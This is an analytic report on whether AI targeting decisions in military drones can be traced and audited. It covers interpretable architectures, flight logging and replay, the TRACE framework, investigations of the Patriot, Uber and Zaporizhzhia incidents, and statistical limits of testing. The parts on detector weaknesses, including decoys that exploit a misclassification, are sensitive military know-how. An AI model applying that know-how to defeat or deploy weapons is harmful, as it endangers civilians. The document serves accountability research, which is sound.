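In 2021, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) flew simulated drones through a redwood forest and a neighbourhood. According to MIT CSAIL's *These neural networks know what they’re doing*, networks called neural circuit policies matched other networks on simple tasks in good weather and beat them on harder ones, such as chasing a moving object through a rainstorm. *Interpretable Autonomous Flight Via Compact Visualizable Neural Circuit Policies* (2022) describes running one of these policies on real hardware. The 200-kilobyte network ran on a Raspberry Pi Zero, a very cheap computer, and controlled a small commercial drone that had to reach a goal and avoid moving obstacles.

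The most extensive tests came from Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*. They trained six kinds of recurrent network on recordings of a human pilot flying a drone towards objects in a wood. Each network then had to find a red camping chair from about 10 metres away, fly the drone to within 2 metres of it and keep it in the centre of the picture for 10 seconds. Each network made 40 flights in each of four places. The hardest was a patio, because other chairs, some of them red, stood near the right one.

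| Network | Training wood | Another part of the wood | City lawn | Brick patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural circuit policy | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| Closed-form liquid network | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |

The closed-form network has the same sparse layout but replaces the step-by-step simulation with a formula that approximates its result. It did best overall. The neural circuit policy's advantage was less consistent, and on the lawn it succeeded on two fewer flights than the LSTM. When the drone started 20 metres from the chair, the closed-form network succeeded on nine flights out of ten, the neural circuit policy on five, and the LSTM on none.

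These are good results for such small networks, but they measure performance rather than traceability. The patio flights most resembled target selection because the network had to pick one chair out of several, and even the best network failed on 13 of its 40 flights there. MIT News quotes Hasani describing the scenarios as "controlled and straightforward".

### How much of the decision is auditable?

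AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) quotes Hasani saying that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". This refers to the 19 control neurons. In the thesis version, the control part has 1,065 trainable parameters and the convolutional front end has 79,420, so about 99% of the parameters belong to an ordinary image network. An auditor can trace a steering command back to a feature from the front end, such as feature 14, but would still have to explain why that feature was high, as with any other image network.

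The researchers used heat maps to study the front end, and these suggested that the neural circuit policy relied on the road's horizon and the purely convolutional network on the roadside. But a map of the front end can fail to show the cause of a failure. Chahine and colleagues describe flights in which the LSTM's front end highlighted the chair but the drone flew away from it.

According to *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), even compact networks may spread a behaviour across many entangled neurons, so individual neurons may not have clear roles. The paper uses decision trees to test whether single neurons correspond to single strategies.

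More recent work puts less emphasis on sparse wiring. Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, connected all 19 neurons to one another and trained several designs to keep a simulated car in its lane. They measured interpretability partly by how closely the neurons' activity tracked the shape of the road, which they calculated as a correlation with the network's own steering output, since steering follows the road. Their preferred design averaged 0.77 in winter scenes, while most of the others scored between 0.3 and 0.55. But a neuron that merely copied the steering command would get a perfect score without explaining the command. Their networks also still had a convolutional front end.

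Liquid networks are also getting larger. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) lists models inspired by them that have 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody could audit a network of that size neuron by neuron.

Steering is also easier to audit than target selection. Any competent driver can normally tell from the picture how to steer, and if the command is slightly wrong, the next frame shows the car drifting and the network can correct it. But a target's status may depend on facts outside the picture, such as who is using a building, and the drone can't undo an attack. Hasani could name a neuron after left turns because the map of the route showed where they were, but no similar map shows which targets are lawful.

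If the drone that hit the tractor had used a neural circuit policy for guidance, an auditor might be able to explain every turn it made. That would not explain the 0.71, which would still have come from the detector.

### Prototype networks

Other designs try to make the recognition step readable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) built an image classifier, described in *This Looks Like That*, that compares parts of a new picture with prototypes, which are parts of training pictures stored for each class. A convolutional network turns each patch of the new picture into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to each prototype's. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these similarities.

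For the tractor, the explanation might show the irrigation pipes in the new frame beside a gun barrel in training picture 4,112. An investigator could see the mistake at once. This would partly meet Feldman and colleagues' request for a machine that can reveal the sources of its behaviour. However, all the training pictures helped to shape the convolutional network that compares the images.

The weak point is the measure of similarity. The network compares patches as lists of numbers, and two patches with similar lists may look nothing alike to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021) showed that deliberately altered pictures, and even ordinary JPEG compression, could lead a prototype network to make incomprehensible matches. Compression matters here because drones often send compressed video. Even when two patches do look alike, the investigator still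 doesn't know whether the network matched their shape, their colour or the mud around them.

### Concept bottlenecks and the tractor

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) described a different restriction in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The network must first score a list of concepts that people chose, and it may use only those scores to reach its answer. In a bird classifier, the concepts include wing colour and beak shape. People have to label both the concepts and the final classes in the training data.

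Suppose the drone's detector had such a bottleneck with four concepts, followed by a linear formula:

raw number = −1.2 + 3.0 × barrel + 2.0 × turret + 1.5 × tracks − 1.3 × large rear wheels

| Concept | Score for the tractor | Effect on the raw number |
|---|---|---|
| Gun barrel | 0.90 | +2.700 |
| Turret | 0.10 | +0.200 |
| Tracks | 0.20 | +0.300 |
| Large rear wheels | 0.85 | −1.105 |
| Constant | | −1.200 |
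| Total | | 0.895 |

The score is again 0.71, but this time the investigator can see how it was produced. The model detected the large rear wheels and almost no sign of a turret, but the barrel outweighed both. Correcting the barrel score to zero lowers the raw number to −1.805 and the final score to 0.14, so the drone would not have attacked. This calculation is exact because the formula is linear. A reviewer could have spotted the problem before the drone flew, because the formula allows something with a barrel, big wheels and no turret to count as an armoured vehicle.

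The decision can be traced back only as far as the barrel score of 0.90, which an ordinary network produced. That network may have relied on the shape of the pipes, or on the mud if barrels and mud usually appeared together in training. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied attribution methods to such models and found that the concept scores did not correspond to meaningful parts of the picture. Attribution methods have their own faults, but the finding is a reason to test each concept separately.

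Concept scores can also carry hidden information. If engineers train both parts of the model together, the first part can lower the final error by giving "barrel" a score of 0.97 in mud and 0.90 on dry ground. The formula then responds to mud through the barrel score. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Rounding each score to yes or no greatly limits the extra information it can carry, but also discards real uncertainty about the concept.

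### Detectors that feed written rules

A neuro-symbolic system combines a learned network with rules that people wrote. Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, give a general formula for one of its units:

y = g(f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), z)

Here f is the usual learned calculation, z is a rule or outside knowledge, and g combines the two. The drone in the tractor example is a simple system of this type, because code checks the detector's output against the threshold and the mission limits.

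A more detailed rule could have saved the tractor, such as one requiring both a barrel and a turret, each with a score of at least 0.60. The tractor's turret score was only 0.10, so the drone would have flown on, and the log could have recorded which condition failed. But under the same rule, the drone would also have flown past an armoured vehicle whose turret was hidden behind a hedge. If a detector judges each of three features correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 86% of the time.

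Written rules are completely traceable, but any detector labels they rely on are not. A rule that forbids attacks on farm machinery doesn't protect a tractor that the detector has labelled as an armoured vehicle. Written rules help most when they use facts from other sources, such as the drone's position, the time or a list of protected sites.

### Networks with almost no connections

A more radical approach would make the whole network readable, including the part that handles the raw input. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this with small language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. During training, they forced nearly all the weights to be zero, and in the sparsest models only about one in a thousand was nonzero. A unit with few connections has fewer ways to contribute to many overlapping patterns.

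Researchers trained sparse and ordinary language models on Python code, then looked for the smallest part of each, or circuit, that could still perform a simple task. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one unit detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double. A later step used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second to the end of the text, where it determined the model's answer. Among models that predicted text equally well, circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse ones.

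A sparse circuit is much closer to a full mechanism than a bottleneck is, because it leaves no front end unexamined. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their tasks were also simple and involved only text, whereas an armoured vehicle can appear at any angle, distance and brightness, so even a sparse circuit for recognising one might be too large to follow.

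### Are traceable models less accurate?

Hagos and Rawat call the opacity of neural networks "a trade-off for their ability to handle complex, high-dimensional data". This is a common view, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, illustrated it with a chart in which more accurate kinds of model were harder to explain. *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (Rudin, 2019) criticized the chart because its axes did not measure anything.

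Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In one of her examples, a short list of rules using age, sex and previous offences predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that may use more than 130 factors. She also argues that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. A readable model may even end up more accurate, because people can find and fix its errors.

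This is convincing for data that arrive as meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences, but a camera frame has no such columns. For images, Rudin points to prototype networks, which have had mixed results. Chen, Li and colleagues tested prototype versions of six convolutional networks on photographs of 200 bird species. One was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary version of the same network, and another was 3.5 points less accurate.

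Concept bottlenecks also tend to lower accuracy by a few points. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that worked on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Task | Restricted model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, prototypes (Chen, Li and colleagues), worst case | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Birds, concepts (Koh and colleagues) | 80.1% | 82.5% |
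| ImageNet, concepts (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 72.0% | 76.1% |

On ImageNet, the share of wrong answers rises from 23.9% to 28.0%, an increase of about one-sixth, which would matter in a weapon. Instead of labelling the concepts by hand, Oikarinen and colleagues used two large black boxes, a language model to suggest concepts and an image-and-text model to match them to pictures. This makes the concepts harder to trust.

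Newer results don't settle the dispute. Farsang and Grosu found that the designs they rated most interpretable also made the smallest steering errors. The OpenAI team found that making weights sparser reduced ability, although the trade-off was milder in larger models. Farsang and Grosu left the front end unrestricted, as did the prototype and concept models, while the sparse models restricted nearly the whole calculation. The loss of accuracy seems small when only the last steps have to be readable, and large when the whole path from the input does. Rudin may therefore be right about many decisions that courts and banks make but too optimistic about a detector that works from pixels.

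None of these experiments measured accuracy on military targets. The test photographs of birds also resembled the training photographs, while a weapon may have to work in a region that its developers never photographed. A readable model could be more accurate than an opaque one in such a region if someone noticed, in time to correct it, that the model was relying on an irrelevant feature such as mud.

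## Logs, replays and wreckage: reconstructing a decision after an attack

To examine the attack on the tractor, an investigator needs the detector the drone carried and the frame it processed. After a real attack, either may be missing. The findings then depend on what the drone recorded and whether the recording survived, no matter how interpretable the drone's network is.

### What an exact replay needs

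A replay requires more than a picture and a file of weights. For the drone that hit the tractor, an investigator would need:

- **Sensor frames.** These include the frame that scored 0.71 and every earlier frame since the tracker picked up the object, because the tracker carries information forward from one frame to the next.
- **Model version and weights.** The copy on the drone may differ from the one on the manufacturer's server. Engineers often round the weights so that a network runs faster on a small computer, and a borderline object might score 0.61 on the rounded copy and 0.59 on the original.
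- **Thresholds.** The 0.60 is one of several. Others decide how far two boxes may overlap before the code discards one, and how long the tracker remembers an object that has disappeared.
- **Mission settings.** These are the permitted area, times and types of target, with any changes the crew sent during the flight.
- **Timing.** A busy processor skips frames. The log has to record which frames the detector analysed and when each result reached the tracker.
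- **Random and hardware-dependent steps.** If the software uses random numbers, the investigator needs the starting value that generated them. Even without any, two computers can give slightly different scores.

The last difference comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which its numbers are added. A computer that kept only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round that to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and different chips may split them differently. Real computers keep far more digits, so the tractor's score would almost certainly still be 0.71. But a score of 0.6000002 on the drone could become 0.5999998 in the laboratory, and the replay would then show the drone flying on. Using the same type of computer makes this less likely.

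Instead of the weights themselves, the log can store a hash of the weights file. This is a short code, commonly 32 bytes, calculated from the whole file, and in practice it changes if anyone alters a single weight. If the manufacturer has kept every version, the investigator can calculate the hash of the file it hands over and compare it with the one in the log to check that this is the network the weapon was running.

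### How much the drone would have to store

The frames take up most of the space. A raw colour frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels, with one byte for each colour in each pixel, is 6,220,800 bytes. At 30 frames a second, that comes to about 187 megabytes a second, or 112 gigabytes in ten minutes.

The detector's outputs take up far less space. Each detection consists of four numbers for the box, one for the class and one for the score. At four bytes per number, that makes 24 bytes. With 100 detections per frame, ten minutes of flight (18,000 frames) produce about 43 MB.

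| What the drone saves | Each second | In ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video, 1920 × 1080 | 187 MB | 112 GB |
| Resized frames that enter the detector, 640 × 640 | 37 MB | 22 GB |
| Detector outputs, 100 per frame | 0.07 MB | 43 MB |

A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 112 GB, but many such cards can't write 187 MB every second. Saving the resized frames is a reasonable compromise. It allows an exact replay of the detector, though not of the code that resized the picture. Ordinary video compression saves much more space. At five megabits a second, ten minutes take up only 375 MB. But it changes the pixels, so a replay might give the tractor a score of 0.68 instead of 0.71. That would be good enough for most purposes, but not for a score close to the threshold.

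The drone could also keep only the last ten seconds of raw video, about 1.9 GB, and continually overwrite the rest. This would preserve the frame behind the final decision. But if the tracker had locked on to a real armoured vehicle half a minute earlier and later drifted to the tractor, the video would not show the original lock.

### Why outputs alone are not enough

A designer short of storage space might save only the outputs, which are about 2,600 times smaller than the raw video. This log would still show that the score of 0.71 was above the threshold and that the drone was inside its permitted area. A sudden jump in the box's position might also reveal that the tracker had switched objects.

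But nobody can recover the frame from the detector's output of 0.71, because an enormous number of different frames would give the same output. Without the frame, the investigator can't replay the decision, calculate an attribution for it or edit out the trailer.

The next best method is to re-enact the scene. The investigator could load another trailer with irrigation pipes, park it in the same field and photograph it from the same height. A high score from the detector would support the theory that it mistakes pipes for gun barrels, but a low score would prove little, since the light, the angle or the mud on the day of the attack might have caused the error.

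### When the weapon destroys its own record

A drone that crashes into its target carries its camera, computer and memory next to an explosive charge, which can destroy any record stored on board. One solution is to transmit the record before impact. Raw video would need a radio link of about 1.5 gigabits a second, while the network's outputs need only about 0.6 megabits a second. But the outputs alone don't allow investigators to replay the decision.

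An attacking drone may have no live link at all. Small Wars Journal describes flying without a constant live link as fairly common in Ukraine, and jamming is one reason a military would want a drone that can finish an attack alone. A second drone could film the result, but from another position, so its footage would not contain the frame the attacking drone processed. A crash-proof recorder, like those on airliners, would add weight and cost to a weapon its makers want to keep light and cheap.

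A recorder that survives may also fall into enemy hands, along with the network. Encryption protects the contents of both, but then only the weapon's owner can read the log. A military could use it to investigate its own attack, but investigators on the side that was attacked would need the owner to give them the key.

### Models that keep learning

Replay is simplest when developers freeze the weights before a mission. A military might instead want its drones to keep learning in the field, for example to adapt to new camouflage. Every update then creates a new version of the model.

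Imagine that reviewers tested a frozen detector and found that a picture of a tractor towing pipes scored 0.55, safely below the threshold. The drones then go into service and train on their own detections, including several lorries with long loads that they wrongly labelled as armoured vehicles. After forty flights, the same picture scores 0.71. Nobody has changed the code or the threshold, but the reviewers' report, though still accurate, describes a model that the drones no longer use. The development record is also out of date, because the training data now include pictures that no person chose or checked.

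Saving the weights after each update partly solves this problem. Three million weights at four bytes each take up 12 MB, so a copy after every flight needs very little storage. A copy every second would take up 7.2 GB in ten minutes. An investigator could then run the tractor frame through the saved versions in order, find the update that pushed the score over 0.60, and look at the pictures the drone had just learned from. The investigator might learn more about the cause this way than from a single frozen model.

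The copies don't help with the review before use, because someone would still have to test each version, and twenty drones that learn separately soon have twenty different models. It is easier to keep the weights frozen in flight, collect the new pictures at the base, and retest each update before loading it onto any drone.

### TRACE: building the record into the robot

Temel proposes designing a robot's software so that it writes down each decision as it makes it. The framework is called TRACE, short for Transparent Reasoning Architecture for Credible Execution. Temel presented it at a conference in February 2026, and the paper became openly available in September. It has four layers:

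1. **Perception** lists each object with its class, position and confidence, and notes which sensor and which region of the data support it.
2. **Belief reasoning** builds a graph of what follows from the objects, such as "aisle blocked", with links back to the evidence.
3. **Action synthesis** picks an action and records the alternatives, the reason for the choice, and the conditions that would have changed it.
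4. **Execution verification** compares the planned action with what the robot did, and saves everything with a timestamp.

In one example, a simulated warehouse robot stopped when a worker stood 1.5 metres away. The log recorded a collision risk of 0.70. It also recorded that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and would have carried on if the risk had been below 0.2.

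TRACE comes with three measures of auditability:

- **Evidence traceability** is the share of the factors in a decision that the log links to a specific sensor reading. If it links three factors out of four, the score is 75%.
- **Temporal continuity** is the share of the time without gaps in the record. Six seconds of gaps in ten minutes give 99%.
- **Decision reconstructability** is the share of decisions for which the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason. A decision counts only if all three are there.

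Temel ran 500 decisions in five simulated situations, such as a pedestrian crossing and a forklift on a collision course. TRACE scored 98.6% for evidence traceability, 99.0% for temporal continuity and 98.1% for decision reconstructability. Logging added about 0.12 milliseconds per decision.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The paper reports that 23 of the 500 decisions were not fully reconstructable, which would make the third score 95.4%, not 98.1%. Temel set the simulation to cut off the recorded reason in 2% of decisions and to fail to generate the alternative conditions in another 2.5%. Those rates alone would produce about 22 failures, so the result mostly reflects the chosen settings. Temel did not run rival methods such as LIME, but estimated their scores from their design. Temel acknowledges that real hardware may behave differently and that nobody has yet tested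 whether investigators find the records useful.

A larger problem for weapons is that all three measures check whether links exist, and a link can include a network's output without explaining it. For the tractor, the log might read: camera frame, region at the edge of the field, armoured vehicle 0.71, threshold 0.60, attack. It could add that the drone would have flown on if the score had been below 0.60. This record would get the highest score on all three measures, but the investigator still wouldn't know why the detector gave the tractor 0.71. TRACE can document the code around a network very well, but it doesn't show how the network itself works.

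It doesn't guarantee a replay either. Temel estimates 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision at ten decisions a second, or 12 to 30 MB for a ten-minute flight. That is too little to include the frames, so the drone would have to save them separately.

### Three investigations compared

In the three cases below, investigators had to reconstruct machine classifications from very different kinds of evidence. Only the drone strike involved a weapon that, according to Ukrainian officials, selected its own targets.

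| | Patriot missile, 2003 | Uber test car, 2018 | Zaporizhzhia drone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system classified objects | Written criteria | Learned perception, followed by written rules | Software trained to recognise targets, according to Ukrainian experts |
| Main evidence | The criteria, the aircraft's data recorder, wreckage and witnesses | Full logs, sensor data, video and a known software version | Wreckage, including readable computers |
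| What investigators could trace | Why the aircraft met the criteria | Each label, and what the code did with it | Equipment and types of target |
| What remained unexplained | The exact fault in the aircraft's identification system | Why the perception software chose those labels | What this drone had detected, if anything |

### The Patriot and the Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

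The summary calls the battery "autonomous" only because it was operating without its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. Its crew decided to fire and had about a minute to do so. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system.

The Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, such as the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" signal. The criteria were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the criteria, and it also failed to reply to the signal.

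The board could therefore explain the classification and what would have changed it. An encrypted reply from the aircraft would have prevented it. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It achieved traceability in the sense of mechanism, at least for the classification, by comparing a written rule with a record of the flight.

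The deaths happened even though the criteria were readable, and the criteria were only one of eight contributory factors, which also included the crew's training and the planning of air routes. The board also couldn't trace everything. It concluded that the Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely in the power supply, but recommended more research into how the system could fail. It noted that it could not have reconstructed events so accurately without the US Army's help, which investigators can't expect from an enemy.

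### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, received records of the whole trip, including video, sensor data and the system's decisions. It also knew the exact software version. Investigators used a playback of the sensor data to build a timeline:

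| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
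| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Much of what followed resulted from rules in the code. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The woman had been walking across the road the whole time, but the software kept treating her as a new object. By the time it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required harder braking than the software's limits allowed. Another rule then delayed any braking for one second in case of a false alarm. After that second, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because its designers had ruled out emergency braking that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The operator, who was supposed to step in, had been streaming a television show on a phone.

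The logs don't show why the perception software classified the woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk and to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. That explains the bad predictions better than the labels, because, according to the same report, the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not predict that they would cross. The NTSB also notes that identifying objects is difficult for any such system, which is true but doesn't explain these particular labels.

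Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is encouraging about the new software, but the test didn't replay the original decision. Uber had also changed several things, including the tracking and the braking rules, so the test can't show which change made the difference. To find out why the old version went wrong, an engineer would have to run that version and change one thing at a time, perhaps by removing the bicycle from the sensor data.

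The case also shows why investigators should want several independent records. Most of the data came from Uber, but the car's original Volvo modules had separately saved between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact, and the NTSB checked that the two sources agreed about the car's motion. The operator told investigators she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not match her account. On the video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The radar had detected her more than three seconds earlier, and the street was much brighter than it looks in the recording. Someone with only the video might have concluded that the car had no time to react.

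Even these logs had a small gap. Because of a communication delay, investigators couldn't tell whether the planned slowdown had begun before the operator grabbed the wheel.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was one of several attacking a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation, which was based on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They had examined wreckage from the fatal drone and from others of the same type, the Molniya. They reported the following:

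- The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted.
- The computer held images of the terrain, which a drone could use to stay on course.
- It also held code showing which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) mentions propane tanks.
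- The drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.

dev.ua describes the code as containing "target templates". It is unclear whether this means a list of class names, a set of example pictures or the trained network itself, which would each be useful for different things.

The accounts also differ over which drone the readable computer came from. Meduza attributes it to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. The wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the New York Times article, and the computers its reporters photographed were in two other drones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* refers to unencrypted modules from "this attack" and from intact test drones. About six drones flew together, so a module from the attack may not have come from the one that killed people. The Insider places the computers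 in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin, but the description of the code relies on statements by Ukrainian officials and experts.

Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. The missing antennas and lack of radio signals are good evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but they don't show that the drones were choosing targets, because a drone on a stored route to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The code is better evidence of choice. Together with the camera, it suggests that operators picked the petrol station and left the software to pick a target within it, such as a tank.

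None of this shows what the fatal drone had selected as its target. Tom's Hardware reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The three victims were therefore probably not its target, and they may have died because of how the drone steered rather than what it recognised. The findings Meduza lists include no camera frames, scores or log from the last seconds. Without those, nobody can tell whether the drone had already detected a propane tank, had mistaken something else for one, or was still following its route when it hit the wall.

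The list of target types is better evidence of what people did than of how this one decision was made. If the Ukrainian description is right, someone deliberately prepared the software to attack propane tanks. That preparation is part of the development record, and it could matter a great deal to an inquiry into who was responsible.

Analysts of captured drones often have to work in this indirect way. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, judges that another Russian drone, the V2U, is moving towards full autonomy. Bondar bases this on the drone's battlefield behaviour, including flights through areas where a pilot could not have controlled it. Laichter (2026), in *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, describes researchers in Kyiv examining part of a Russian Geran drone, a device that measures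 the Earth's magnetic field for navigation. Such behaviour and parts indicate what a type of drone can do, but they rarely explain a particular attack.

If the weights also survived on one of the unencrypted computers, Ukrainian experts could run the network on footage of the petrol station, filmed along the drone's likely approach, and see whether it picked out the tanks, a parked car or a person. They could also hide parts of the picture and see how the network's scores changed. This would be a re-enactment rather than a replay of the drone's own footage, but it could show whether the software was liable to mistake people for targets.

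## What an audit can establish and what the rules require

An audit examines whether a system, and the people responsible for it, met stated requirements. Most audits have the owner's cooperation, and most happen before anyone has fired the weapon. Ukrainian experts who take apart a Russian drone are auditing it without the owner's consent. The drone that hit the tractor should have gone through two audits before its first mission: a legal review, and a round of testing and approval. The strike should now be investigated, which is another kind of audit.

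### Three audits

A legal review decides whether a state could lawfully use the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that are party to the protocol to conduct one whenever they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon. Government lawyers usually do the review, working from a description of the weapon, the plan for using it and other people's test results. They may approve the weapon with conditions, for example by allowing the drone only in areas that farmers have left. Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish the review.

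The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but Ukraine's delegate argued at UN talks in September 2026 that membership is a poor guide to practice, since some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures and some members have none. The source, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), is a speech-recognition transcript, so the wording may be slightly off.

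During testing and approval, engineers and military test staff measure how well the weapon works, and a senior official decides whether that is good enough. The testers need the exact version of the model that will go into service, and images the developers never used in training.

After an incident, the armed force that carried out the attack normally investigates first. Prosecutors or an international inquiry may follow, usually with much less access. All of them need access to the witnesses and to everything required for a replay.

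The table shows what each audit could learn about the tractor from each sense of traceability.

| | Legal review | Testing and approval | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development record | Did the training pictures include farm vehicles? | Did any test pictures also appear in training? | Who approved this version, and what did they know? |
| Replay | Can the manufacturer reproduce the failures it reported? | Does the version on the drone give the same scores as the tested one? | Did this network really give the tractor 0.71? |
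| Attribution | Does the detector seem to rely on features that civilian vehicles share? | Which part of the picture should testers vary next? | Which part of the frame pushed the score up? |
| Mechanism | How will the weapon behave in places where nobody has tested it? | Which other objects could cause the same mistake? | Why did pipes count as a gun barrel? |

A military can answer the questions in the top two rows if it keeps the right files. Answering those in the bottom two rows requires methods that often fail or give conflicting results. Legal review would perhaps benefit most from knowing how a network produces its outputs, because lawyers have to judge uses that nobody has tried, but lawyers are also the least likely to be able to examine a network themselves.

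### What 3,000 clean trials prove

A ministry may respond that it has tested the detector thoroughly and so doesn't need to know how it works. Statistical methods can measure how much assurance that testing provides.

Suppose the detector makes a wrong decision with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can work out the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

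(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of test runs of this length would have no failures. To lower the bound to 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
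|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The shortcut 3/n is too rough for very short runs, so the table uses the exact formula.)

In the Ukrainian trial of drones that finish an attack on their own, each company had three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Even three hits would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63%. The trial was a sensible way to weed out designs that don't work, but it could not show that any drone was reliable.

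The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. If the chance of mistaking a single harmless vehicle for a target is 0.1%, a drone that passes 200 harmless vehicles on a flight has an 18% chance of mistaking at least one of them. 3,000 frames from a single video are not 3,000 independent trials, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Running a detector with fixed weights twice on the same frame adds no information.

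A system can have a low failure rate overall but a high one for a particular kind of vehicle. If 30 of the 3,000 vehicles in the tests were tractors, the upper bound on the failure rate for tractors is 9.5%, even though the system made no errors in the tests. If three of those tractors were towing pipes, the upper bound for tractors towing pipes is 63%, the same as for the Ukrainian drones.

### When conditions change or the enemy adapts

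The calculation assumes that the weapon will encounter the same mixture of objects in use as in the tests. Suppose a detector attacks every tractor towing pipes and makes no other mistakes. In the region where the military tests it, one vehicle in 10,000 is such a tractor, so the detector has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. In another region, during the irrigation season, one vehicle in 50 is such a tractor, and the same network with the same weights has a failure rate of 2%, twenty times the bound.

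Random trials estimate how often the detector fails on typical pictures, but no number of them can bound its failure rate against an enemy who deliberately chooses objects to make it fail. The enemy only has to find one kind of picture on which the detector always fails. An army that discovered that the detector misidentifies pipes could scatter decoys across farmland to use up its opponent's drones, which would also put farmers at some risk.

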